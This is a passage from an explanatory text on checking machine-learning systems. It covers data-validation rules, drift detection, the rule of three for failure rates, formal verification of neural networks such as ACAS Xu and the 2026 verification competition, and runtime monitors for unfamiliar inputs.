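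|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 | −999 | ran | 31 | Rejected: the temperature is below 5 |
| North | 24 | 12 | ran | 36 | Rejected: the hour is above 23 |
| North | 8 | 12 | idle | 36 | Accepted |

The last record can't be true, because a boiler that was idle for the whole hour can't have supplied 36 kW. Yet each field is within its limits, and the model would predict 36 kW at 12 °C. A rule covering two fields would catch the error by requiring heat_kw to be 0 when the boiler is idle.

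Someone has to think of each rule that checks fields against each other. Five fields make 10 pairs, which a person could review in an afternoon. The roughly 60 features in Cloudflare's bot model make about 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2), and some impossible records can be detected only by checking three fields together.

### Ranges learned from past data

Engineers rarely write hundreds of ranges by hand, and usually have a program propose them. The program profiles a sample of past data by recording each field's smallest and largest values, the categories that occur and the share of missing entries, then turns these figures into draft rules. After an engineer edits the draft, the program compares each new batch of data with it and reports the differences. TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning software, includes a tool that creates schemas this way, and *deequ data quality validation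 for machine learning pipelines* describes an Amazon tool that suggests constraints from profiles of large datasets.

Google had already built such a system for its own products. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) reported that hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty was that machine-learning software tends to "soldier on in the face of unexpected patterns" instead of stopping. They credited the system with catching errors early, improving models through better data, and saving engineers hours of debugging. Because they built the system themselves, their account is better evidence that such checks can run at this scale than of how much harm the checks prevented.

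A range copied from a sample's minimum and maximum is too narrow. If 999 past temperatures and one new one all come from the same unchanged process, the new reading is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, and it falls outside the old range only if it ranks first or last. The chance of that is 2 in 1,000. This is tolerable for one field, but if a record has 100 independent fields, each checked this way, the chance that a valid record fails at least one check is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

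The engineer therefore has to decide how far to widen the ranges. If the check accepts outdoor temperatures between −20 and 50 instead of between 5 and 40, it stops raising false alarms in winter but also accepts an error code of −1.

The rules can also reflect accidents in the sample. If the sample contains a single −999 from an old sensor fault, the proposed range starts at −999, and every later error code passes the check unless the reviewer notices. A range that is too narrow is harder to spot. If the firm happened to collect its sample during two mild winters, the proposed lower limit of 5 °C only describes the weather in those years, but a reviewer may take it for a fact about the building.

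### Comparing training data with live data

The −1s in the Google outage were legal values, so a range rule would have missed the change in how often they occurred. Data-validation tools therefore also compare whole batches. TensorFlow's tool compares training data with live data to find differences, called training-serving skew, and compares successive batches to find drift.

For a field with categories, a simple measure is the largest change in any category's share:

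d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of category i in the training data and qᵢ is its share in the live data. If the boiler ran in 70% of the training hours and 45% of the live hours, d is 0.25. With an alert set at 0.1, the tool would flag this batch. The cause could be a broken boiler sensor, or it could be May.

Small batches also cross such a threshold by chance. Even if nothing has changed and the hours are independent, the share in a batch of 24 records will differ from 70% by more than 10 percentage points about one time in four.

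Comparing shares can miss serious errors as well. If the live software swaps the temperatures of two buildings, the distribution of temperatures stays the same, but each building gets the prediction meant for the other. To catch this, engineers can save some inputs as the live model received them, run the training software on the same raw data, and compare the results record by record. If one program counts 40 clicks and the other counts 3, engineers can tell that the two count at different times, even if both numbers are ordinary.

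When an alert points to a real change, someone still has to find out what kind. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of an online shop whose records show a sudden fall in visits from younger users. An advertising campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily shifted the traffic, in which case the engineers should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other information, such as error logs and campaign dates, to choose the right response.

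### What organisations do now

Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies, describe a fairly improvised practice in which engineers who deploy a new model typically write its monitoring rules from their own judgement. A rule might, for example, send an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent. Often the only record of the decision is a Slack conversation or somebody's private notes. The rule is executable, but the assumption behind it is no better documented than BH's margin was. An engineer who inherits the rule can see the ten per cent threshold but cannot tell whether it came from an analysis or a guess.

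Practitioners also complain of alert fatigue, in which people stop looking at alerts because so many are false. Researchers have apparently not made this a priority. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) examined 136 works, including 36 from outside academic publishing, such as company documentation and blogs. They list only one whose goal was to prevent alert fatigue. Data-quality problems and novel inputs each motivated 5% of the works or fewer. The figure for novel inputs is low partly because the reviewers left out papers that only presented a new method for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs. They also left out work on large language models. Both reviews count publications, which need not match what companies do.

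*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at Meta to reduce false alarms. On the company's own data, the new method's precision, the share of its alerts that point to real errors, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If 20 of every 100 alerts had been real with the earlier method, 42 would be real with the new one. That would save engineers a lot of time, though more than half of the alerts would still be false.

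Newer tools try to recover assumptions from the program that uses the data. *PrismaDV* and its companion paper, *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), describe a system in which language models read the program's code, find which fields it uses, infer what it assumes about them, and write the corresponding checks. For instance, if the code takes the logarithm of a field, the field must be positive, whatever the past data looked like. The system also links each check to the lines of code behind it, so an engineer can see why the rule exists, which addresses the weakness of the rules kept in Slack.

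But the system discards any check that fails on its sample. This removes many mistaken checks but can also remove correct ones. If the program takes the logarithm of a field and the sample already contains a −1 there, the system drops the rule "must be positive" and again treats an accident of past data as normal.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes software agents that write a new contract for every data-processing task. A contract can state the permitted range of a column, whether its values must be unique, and whether the number of rows may grow. Separate monitors watch for sudden changes and issue a warning when a table grows by 500% or more. Cloudflare's feature list grew from about 60 entries to more than 200. If the total was not far above 200, the increase was well under 500%, and the monitors could easily have missed it. A rule that feature names must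 be unique would have caught the file at the first repeated row, regardless of its size.

### Correct data that fail the check

A strict schema will eventually reject something true. Suppose the owners of the North building install a heat pump alongside the boiler. On a mild day the heat pump supplies all 20 kW and the boiler is off, so the rule that caught the impossible record now rejects every accurate one. The rule was correct when written, but it depended on the boiler being the only source of heat, and the schema had no field for that.

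If the firm drops the rejected records from its training data, the next model will learn nothing about the heat pump. Likewise, every record from a morning colder than the 5 °C limit fails the check, so the firm never collects the examples it would need to extend the model's range, and the limit stays in place. The firm can avoid this by setting rejected records aside, provided somebody inspects them. *PrismaDV* observes that engineers mostly extend their checks after repairing a production problem by hand. The checks therefore tend to cover failures the organisation has already had.

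People can also change the rules too readily. An engineer who gets the same false alarm every morning will be tempted to widen the limit until it stops, and after a few changes the range may admit the error codes it was meant to exclude. Teams can reduce this risk by requiring a written reason and a second person's approval for each change, as many do for code, although this also slows legitimate changes.

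Each check also needs a planned response, and the right one depends on where the check runs. A suspicious training record can wait until Monday, but a live reading of −999 on a January night requires an immediate response because the building needs heat within the hour and the controller still has to operate the boiler.

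## Testing and proof before deployment

A range check blocks some inputs and passes the rest to the model. Before the heating firm installs its software, it can test the software with both kinds of input. For some systems, engineers can also prove that no input in a stated range produces a bad output. Both are ways of studying the system itself, so they provide evidence mainly about the first claim, that the design is right for the expected inputs.

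### Looking for inputs that fail

The testers of the firm's thermometer program tried no more than 50 readings because they expected no more. A boundary test uses inputs at and just either side of a program's limit. For a program with room for 100 readings, the tester tries 99, 100 and 101, since programmers often make mistakes at the limit, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most". These tests take little work, but somebody has to know where the limit is. The number of tests also grows quickly when several inputs have limits. The six numerical ranges in the runway finder's ODD have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of lowest and highest values, which a computer can test in a moment, but 60 ranges would have more than 10¹⁸.

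Fuzzing can find a limit that the testers don't know about. A program called a fuzzer produces large numbers of strange inputs, often by damaging valid ones, and records which crash the system. If a fuzzer had started from Cloudflare's normal file of about 60 features and copied blocks of lines at random, doubling the file twice would have given about 240 features and crashed the server in the test.

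A crash is the easiest failure to recognise, though. The heating model returns a number even for −999, so the fuzzer needs another way to recognise bad outputs. A contract that limits the output would provide one. Comparing two runs also works. The tester may not know how much heat the building needs at 7 °C, but the model's answer should never be lower than its answer at 12 °C.

Scenario search suits systems whose input is a whole sequence of events. Engineers build a simulation, decide what can vary, and let a program look for the combination with the worst result. For a self-driving car, the program might vary the car's speed and a pedestrian's position and pace, measure the smallest gap between them, and keep adjusting the settings to narrow that gap. This can find rare failures much faster than random driving. If Uber's engineers had let the search vary where the pedestrian crossed,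 it would probably have exposed the software's trouble with people away from crossings. But the search only explores the settings it is given, so somebody would first have had to think of putting pedestrians away from crossings.

A failure found in any of these ways is real, at least in the simulation. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It tests inputs that look likely to cause trouble, so engineers can't use its results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. They need trials that resemble normal use to do that.

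### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest plausible p satisfies

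(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials in total.

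Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if the software had driven alone every time and never hit anyone, the rule of three would only have put its collision rate below about one in 17,000 drives, with 95% confidence. The operators could brake, so the record supports only a weaker claim about the software.

### Trials that share a cause

The heating model makes one prediction an hour, so three million predictions would take 342 years in one building. The firm could instead install the model in 1,000 buildings and finish in 125 days. If those days run from May to early September, all the buildings go through the same summer and none has a frost. A model that fails in frost will fail in all 1,000 buildings on the same night. The three million predictions would provide no evidence about how the model performs in frost, and roughly one trial's worth about how it performs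 in hot summers.

The same problem affects images. Suppose engineers test a model on three million video frames from 300 landings. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and each landing has one runway and one kind of weather. If the runway and weather decide whether the model fails, the engineers have only 300 independent trials. That supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, rather than the one in a million that three million independent frames would support. A shared cause can also affect many systems at once after deployment, as when the San Francisco power cut held up many of Waymo's cars.

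A single failure rate can also hide differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing an operational design domain into situations and keeping separate evidence for each one. Its simplified example has eight situations, formed from two values each for rain, wind and time of day. Suppose a detector passes 10,000 trials, of which only 100 took place in heavy rain. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall failure rate, but 3% on the failure rate in heavy rain.

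In this method each situation also has an uncertainty,

u = W / (N + W),

where N is the number of observations in that situation and W is a fixed weight, usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, success and failure, u is about 2% for the 100 rainy trials and 0.02% for the other 9,900. Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector of people, cars and other road objects. They report that it exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had concealed.

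Each yes-or-no condition used to divide the domain doubles the number of situations, so ten conditions produce 1,024, many of which may contain no data. The method also depends on the failure rate being roughly constant within each situation. If "rain" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts, the original problem recurs within that situation.

To get an overall failure rate, engineers have to weight the rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in heavy rain. In a town where it rains heavily 1% of the time, it misses about 0.15% overall. Where it rains heavily 30% of the time, the same detector misses about 1.6%, roughly ten times as many. The overall rate therefore depends on an assumption about the inputs the system will receive in operation, which the trials did not test.

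### Equal scores, different models

Random trials have another weakness when the system has learned its behaviour. Consider a family of heating models:

demand = 50 − 1.2T + k × max(0, 5 − T),

where k can be any number. At 5 °C and above, the last term is zero, so every model in the family makes the same predictions and gets the same test score. At −15 °C the formula gives 68 + 20k kilowatts. That is 68 kW if k is 0, 44 kW if k is −1.2 and 88 kW if k is 1. No amount of data from 5 to 40 °C can favour one of these models over another. Whichever one the firm installs, something other than the data has chosen k.

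In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks by the same recipe, varying only the random choices made during training. Within a group, the networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera not in the training data. They called this problem underspecification.

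Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models and found that those with better scores on ordinary test data usually also did better on changed data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) then found real datasets on which the opposite happened. Ordinary scores are therefore often useful for choosing between models, but nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a given case is an exception.

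Which of two models performs better can change even between similar tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list two networks for recognising German traffic signs. The first identified 96.5% of German test signs and the second 95.3%. On Chinese signs of the types that both countries use, the second did better, with 83.9% against 81.5%. A buyer who had seen only the German scores would have picked the worse network for China. The networks differ in design and picture size, so the reversal may not be due to chance in training.

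For the same reason, a team that retrains its network has to repeat its stress tests, even if the ordinary score hasn't changed.

### Bounds on every output

Tests can only try some inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a range. The following small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − h2

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Many networks use it as the non-linear step between layers.

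Interval bounds follow the smallest and largest possible values through the network, one step at a time.

1. Since 2·x1 lies between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 1, 2·x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 2. The ReLU removes the negative part, so h1 lies between 0 and 2.
2. Similarly, x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output y is lowest when h1 is at its lowest and h2 at its highest, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. It is highest at 2 − 0 = 2.

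These few lines of arithmetic prove that y stays between −1 and 2 for infinitely many inputs. The true minimum is −0.5, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1. The calculated lower bound is below that because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. It combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, but h2 reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then h1 is also 1.

A boundary test can cause the opposite error. At the four corners of the input range, y is 0, 0, 0 and 2, so a tester who tried only the corners might wrongly conclude that y is never negative.

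*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval bounds are sound but not complete. For example, the network meets the requirement that y never falls below −0.8, but a lower bound of −1 is not enough to prove it.

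The usual remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and calculate a bound for each.

| x1 | x2 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 |

The pieces cover the whole range, and y cannot fall below −0.75 in any of them, so the requirement holds. Further cuts would bring the bound closer to −0.5. This approach, called branch and bound, takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every value in a small photograph with 3,072 values would make 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers therefore choose their cuts carefully. They can also split on the ReLUs instead of the inputs, because once they fix which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network is linear.

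If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, then h1 is 4, h2 is 1 and y is 3, above the proven maximum of 2. The proof is correct, but it covered only inputs up to 1, and x1 is outside that range.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gave researchers an early realistic case. It advises whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

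Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed and all had been independent, the rule of three would have bounded the failure rate at two in a million for encounters like the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) argued that such testing could not rule out faults between the tested points, and set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

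Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine, making 45 combinations. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

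The researchers wrote ten properties, each with its own input range. Here are four of them.

| Property | Distance (feet) | Angle to intruder | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | At least 55,948 | Any | At least 1,145 | At most 60 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
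| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never wins | 1,500 to 1,800 | −3.4° to 3.4° | At least 980 | At least 960 | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, "strong right" wins | 250 to 400 | 11.5° to 22.9° | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 | Proved for the one network tested |
| 7. With large vertical separation, a strong turn never wins | 0 to 60,760 | Any | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | No answer for the one network tested |

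Properties 3 and 5 also restrict the intruder's heading, to within about 2.4° and 0.3° of directly opposite.

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "zero" and "not zero", far too many to check one at a time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and it can often rule out large groups of combinations together. Checking Property 1 still took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits for the 41 networks on which the algorithm reached an answer.

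Across all ten properties, the researchers checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. They proved 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. In those cases the property was too strict. The other violation, of property 8, was a real disagreement with the original table, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

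The proved properties are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. The range for property 5 fills about six billionths of the volume of the range for property 7. Volume is only a crude measure of how much the easier proof leaves out, since close encounters matter more than distant ones. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3° in that time. The proof shows that the network doesn't report a clear path at that moment. It can't show that the aircraft will miss each other, which Katz and colleagues said would need a further analysis of what happens when the aircraft follow the advice.

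Verifiers have improved much since then. The 2026 competition used an enlarged set of 186 pairs built from the same ten properties, with a 116-second limit for each. Three tools settled every pair, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in the other 47.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check over a given range of inputs, and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample, or give no answer. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

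The 94% does not give the chance that a verifier will solve a new user's problem. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Other sets were much harder, as the results of the best tool on each show:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
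| Generated road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters matters less here than one might expect. The networks for road pictures include some of the largest in the competition, but only five numbers can vary, so a verification tool has far fewer inputs to cover. The comparison with CIFAR-100 is a little unfair, because the proposers of that benchmark had removed the photographs that a simple method could already handle. The largest network entered had 138 million parameters, but that doesn't mean anybody verified it.

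Finding failures remains easier than proving there are none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then attempts a proof without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winning tool's total, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% of the winning tool's total.

Unanswered problems can also make comparisons misleading. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks trained to resist small changes to photographs. The wider network was correct on 85.4% of the test pictures, and the narrower one on 83.5%. The winning tool proved the wider network correct and resistant on 60.3% of the pictures, compared with 66.0% for the narrower one. But after 1,000 seconds per picture, it had not reached a result for 14.3% of the wider network's pictures and 6.6% of the narrower one's, so the wider network may be just as resistant but harder to verify.

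### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one.

False proofs are the dangerous kind of error, and the organisers can't always catch them because they usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check it. But if one tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the false proof counts as correct, so the recorded errors may not include every false proof.

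SoundnessBench is a set of problems that tests verification tools for false proofs. It hides counterexamples where ordinary searches have trouble finding them. Its proposers stated in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that every problem in the set had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug. For the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want each tool to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

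Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different network from the one in use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In one common format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more digit than the format has. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one, and they built networks to exploit this gap.

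For a network nobody has tampered with, rounding should matter mainly when the output is very close to the limit, so a proof with a comfortable margin is safer than one that barely succeeds. Engineers could also verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with general software verifiers. Half of the verifiers returned a notable number of wrong verdicts, and none was ready for networks of realistic size.

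### From a proven range to the real world

A correct proof that applies to the deployed program establishes the first claim for the stated property, that the assumed range A lies within the model scope S. No set of tests can do that for a range with infinitely many inputs. But engineers choose A before the proof begins, and the verifier does not check whether real inputs stay inside it. For example, Property 7 of ACAS Xu covers intruders flying at up to 1,200 feet per second. A proof of it would be valid even if some real intruders flew faster, and engineers would need air traffic records to find out whether any do. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise argue that a verified property of a model has practical value only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions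 about its environment. They add that proof scales badly to very large models.

The engineers could write A down for ACAS Xu because distances, angles and speeds have limits that people understand, but this is much harder for pictures. Most of the competition's image problems take one test photograph and let every pixel value change slightly. If each of 3,072 values can move one step up or down on a scale of 256, the range contains up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of these pictures, which look like the same photograph to a person, but it does not cover the same scene in snow or from a few steps to the left.

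Some researchers have tried to state more meaningful ranges. One set of problems in the competition lets a camera move through a room, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It reuses a design that Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In this design, a second network draws the camera's view and passes it to the controller. The second network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The assumed range then has only four dimensions, so a verifier can search it. But the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw, which may not include a real camera's view of a wet surface or a parked truck.

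## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

Tests and proofs completed before deployment can't show which inputs will arrive afterwards. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's inputs or outputs during use and flags those it classifies as unsafe. Checking each input as it arrives gives the system a chance to react to inputs outside the assumed range, though the monitor can't prevent them from arriving.

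The line of code that rejects temperatures outside 5 to 40 °C is a simple monitor. It works because someone could write down the limits for a single number. A picture has thousands or millions of numbers, and it is much harder to decide what to compare them with.

### Three targets

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the kind of input they should catch.

- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor flags inputs from outside the written operating conditions. It often needs other sensors, such as those that give an aircraft's position.
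- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor flags inputs unlike the training data, using properties of the input itself.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor flags inputs on which this particular model will probably err, using numbers from inside the network or from its output.

An input can belong to any one of these groups without belonging to the others. An aircraft 5,600 metres from the runway's aiming point is outside the landing system's ODD, which ends at 5,556 metres, but its picture looks almost the same as one from 5,500 metres, and the network will probably handle it. A scratched lens may produce pictures unlike any in the training data while the aircraft stays within every written limit. The network can also mislabel an ordinary picture, which the first two monitors would not normally flag.

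The labels cause some confusion, because researchers have published most detectors as OOD detection, including many that read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues would call those OMS monitors, since an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from the network's poor handling of a normal one. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of scoring the same detector, based on whether it flags unfamiliar inputs or whether it flags inputs that the model gets wrong.

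### Five detectors

The simplest detector measures a few properties of each picture, such as its average brightness, and compares them with limits set from the training data. Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and placed the limits at extreme quantiles, so that only a small share of the curve, such as 1%, lies beyond each limit. Their monitor flags a picture if any property falls outside its limits. If the limits cut off 1% at each end and the four properties were independent, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of pictures from the same source as the training data.

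Softmax confidence uses the network's output instead. A classifier gives each label k a score z_k, and the softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

The detector flags the input if the largest confidence, p_k, is too low. If a picture scores 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the confidence in "cat" is e^4 / (e^4 + e^1) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 95%.

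The energy score uses the same outputs but keeps their overall size:

s = ln Σ exp(z_j).

The picture above has an energy score of 4.05. A second picture with scores of 0.5 and −2.5 has the same gap of 3 between its labels, so its softmax confidence is also 95%, but its energy score is 0.55. A detector that flags low energy scores can therefore separate two pictures with the same softmax confidence.

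Distance detectors work with features, the list of numbers that the network has computed just before its final layer. From the training pictures, engineers calculate the average feature list μ_c for each label c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from a new picture's features φ to that average satisfies

d_c² = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c),

and the detector flags the picture if even the smallest of these distances is large. When the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual spread, squares the results and adds them. Suppose a label has average features (10, 3) with spreads of 2 and 0.1. For a picture with features (12, 3.5), d² is 1² + 5² = 26. The second feature differs by only 0.5, but it contributes almost all of the total because it normally hardly varies.

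A box abstraction is a range check on the features. The program records the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data and flags any picture with a value outside that range. A single box can include large regions that contain no training pictures. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 in some training pictures and between 9 and 10 in the rest, a box from 0 to 10 would accept a value of 5. The program therefore usually sorts the training pictures into clusters and draws a box around each.

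Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the training pictures that the network mislabels, because they stretch the boxes. Across 54 test scenarios, this let the boxes catch an average of 77% of the network's errors, up from 75%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Why a network can be confident far from its data

Suppose the heating firm trains a classifier to predict whether demand will be "heavy" or "light", and the score for "heavy" exceeds the score for "light" by

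(20 − T) / 5,

where T is the outdoor temperature. At 5 °C the gap is 3 and the softmax confidence in "heavy" is 95%. When the broken sensor sends −999, the gap is 203.8 and the confidence differs from 100% by less than one part in 10⁸⁸. The error code produces more confidence than any real temperature could.

Networks built from linear steps and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, behave in a similar way far from their training data. Start from a familiar input and move away from it in a fixed direction, and let t be the distance travelled. Each ReLU in the first layer receives a number of the form a + bt, which changes sign at most once. Beyond the last of these changes, every first-layer output is either zero or a straight-line function of t, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer, and so on. At some distance the last ReLU has switched, and from there on the score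 for each label is

z_k = a_k + b_k·t.

The gap between two labels' scores is then (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)t. If one label has a larger slope than all the others, its lead grows without limit as t increases, and its softmax confidence approaches 100%. If that slope is also positive, the energy score rises too, so the energy detector also rates the input as more familiar the further away it is. Distance and box detectors do better on these inputs, because a feature that keeps growing eventually leaves its usual range.

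This argument explains mistakes such as the missing division by 255, which sent the network values far beyond its training range, but not why a network is confident about an ordinary photograph of something it has no label for. Some networks rescale numbers between layers using each input's own spread, which can stop the growth. Pixel values also have a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data.

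### Rare inputs and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers often choose one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, or 95% of correct predictions, so the other 5% set off false alarms.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is out of range, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and flags 5% of the normal ones. Among a million inputs it would produce these results:

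| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Of the 50,090 alarms, 95 are true, or about one in 527. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a million inputs in about 28 hours, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag only about one normal input in 10,500 while still catching 95% of the bad ones.

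The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of a detector, doesn't reveal this problem. It is based on comparing one random unfamiliar input with one random familiar one, so it is the same whether unfamiliar inputs are half of all inputs or one in 10,000.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until several video frames in a row are flagged. If each normal frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a particular three in a row would all be flagged about once in 8,000 times. But neighbouring frames aren't independent. If a harmless but unusually pale runway gets one frame flagged, the next two will probably be flagged as well. Waiting also delays the alarm, which matters in a system that has to act within a second.

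The best threshold for a monitor depends on inputs that the engineers may never have seen. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 monitors against nine kinds of threat, including unfamiliar objects, changes in picture quality and deliberate attacks. They tuned each threshold on different sets of data, then tested it on ordinary pictures mixed with one threat. The monitors did best when the tuning data contained both ordinary pictures and examples of that same threat. Adding other threats did not make up for missing examples.

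Tuning a monitor on the same kind of unfamiliar input used to test it weakens many published results, because engineers install monitors largely to deal with threats they have not foreseen. If a tester tunes the threshold on half of the unfamiliar pictures and reports the score on the other half, the score measures how the monitor handles a threat that somebody foresaw.

Dang and colleagues also found that the measure used for tuning mattered. At first they chose thresholds with the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold made the monitor reject every test picture. For cases where nobody knows the threat, they recommend tuning on ordinary data alone, with the measure

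g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct predictions, so it scores zero.

### Three monitors on a landing system

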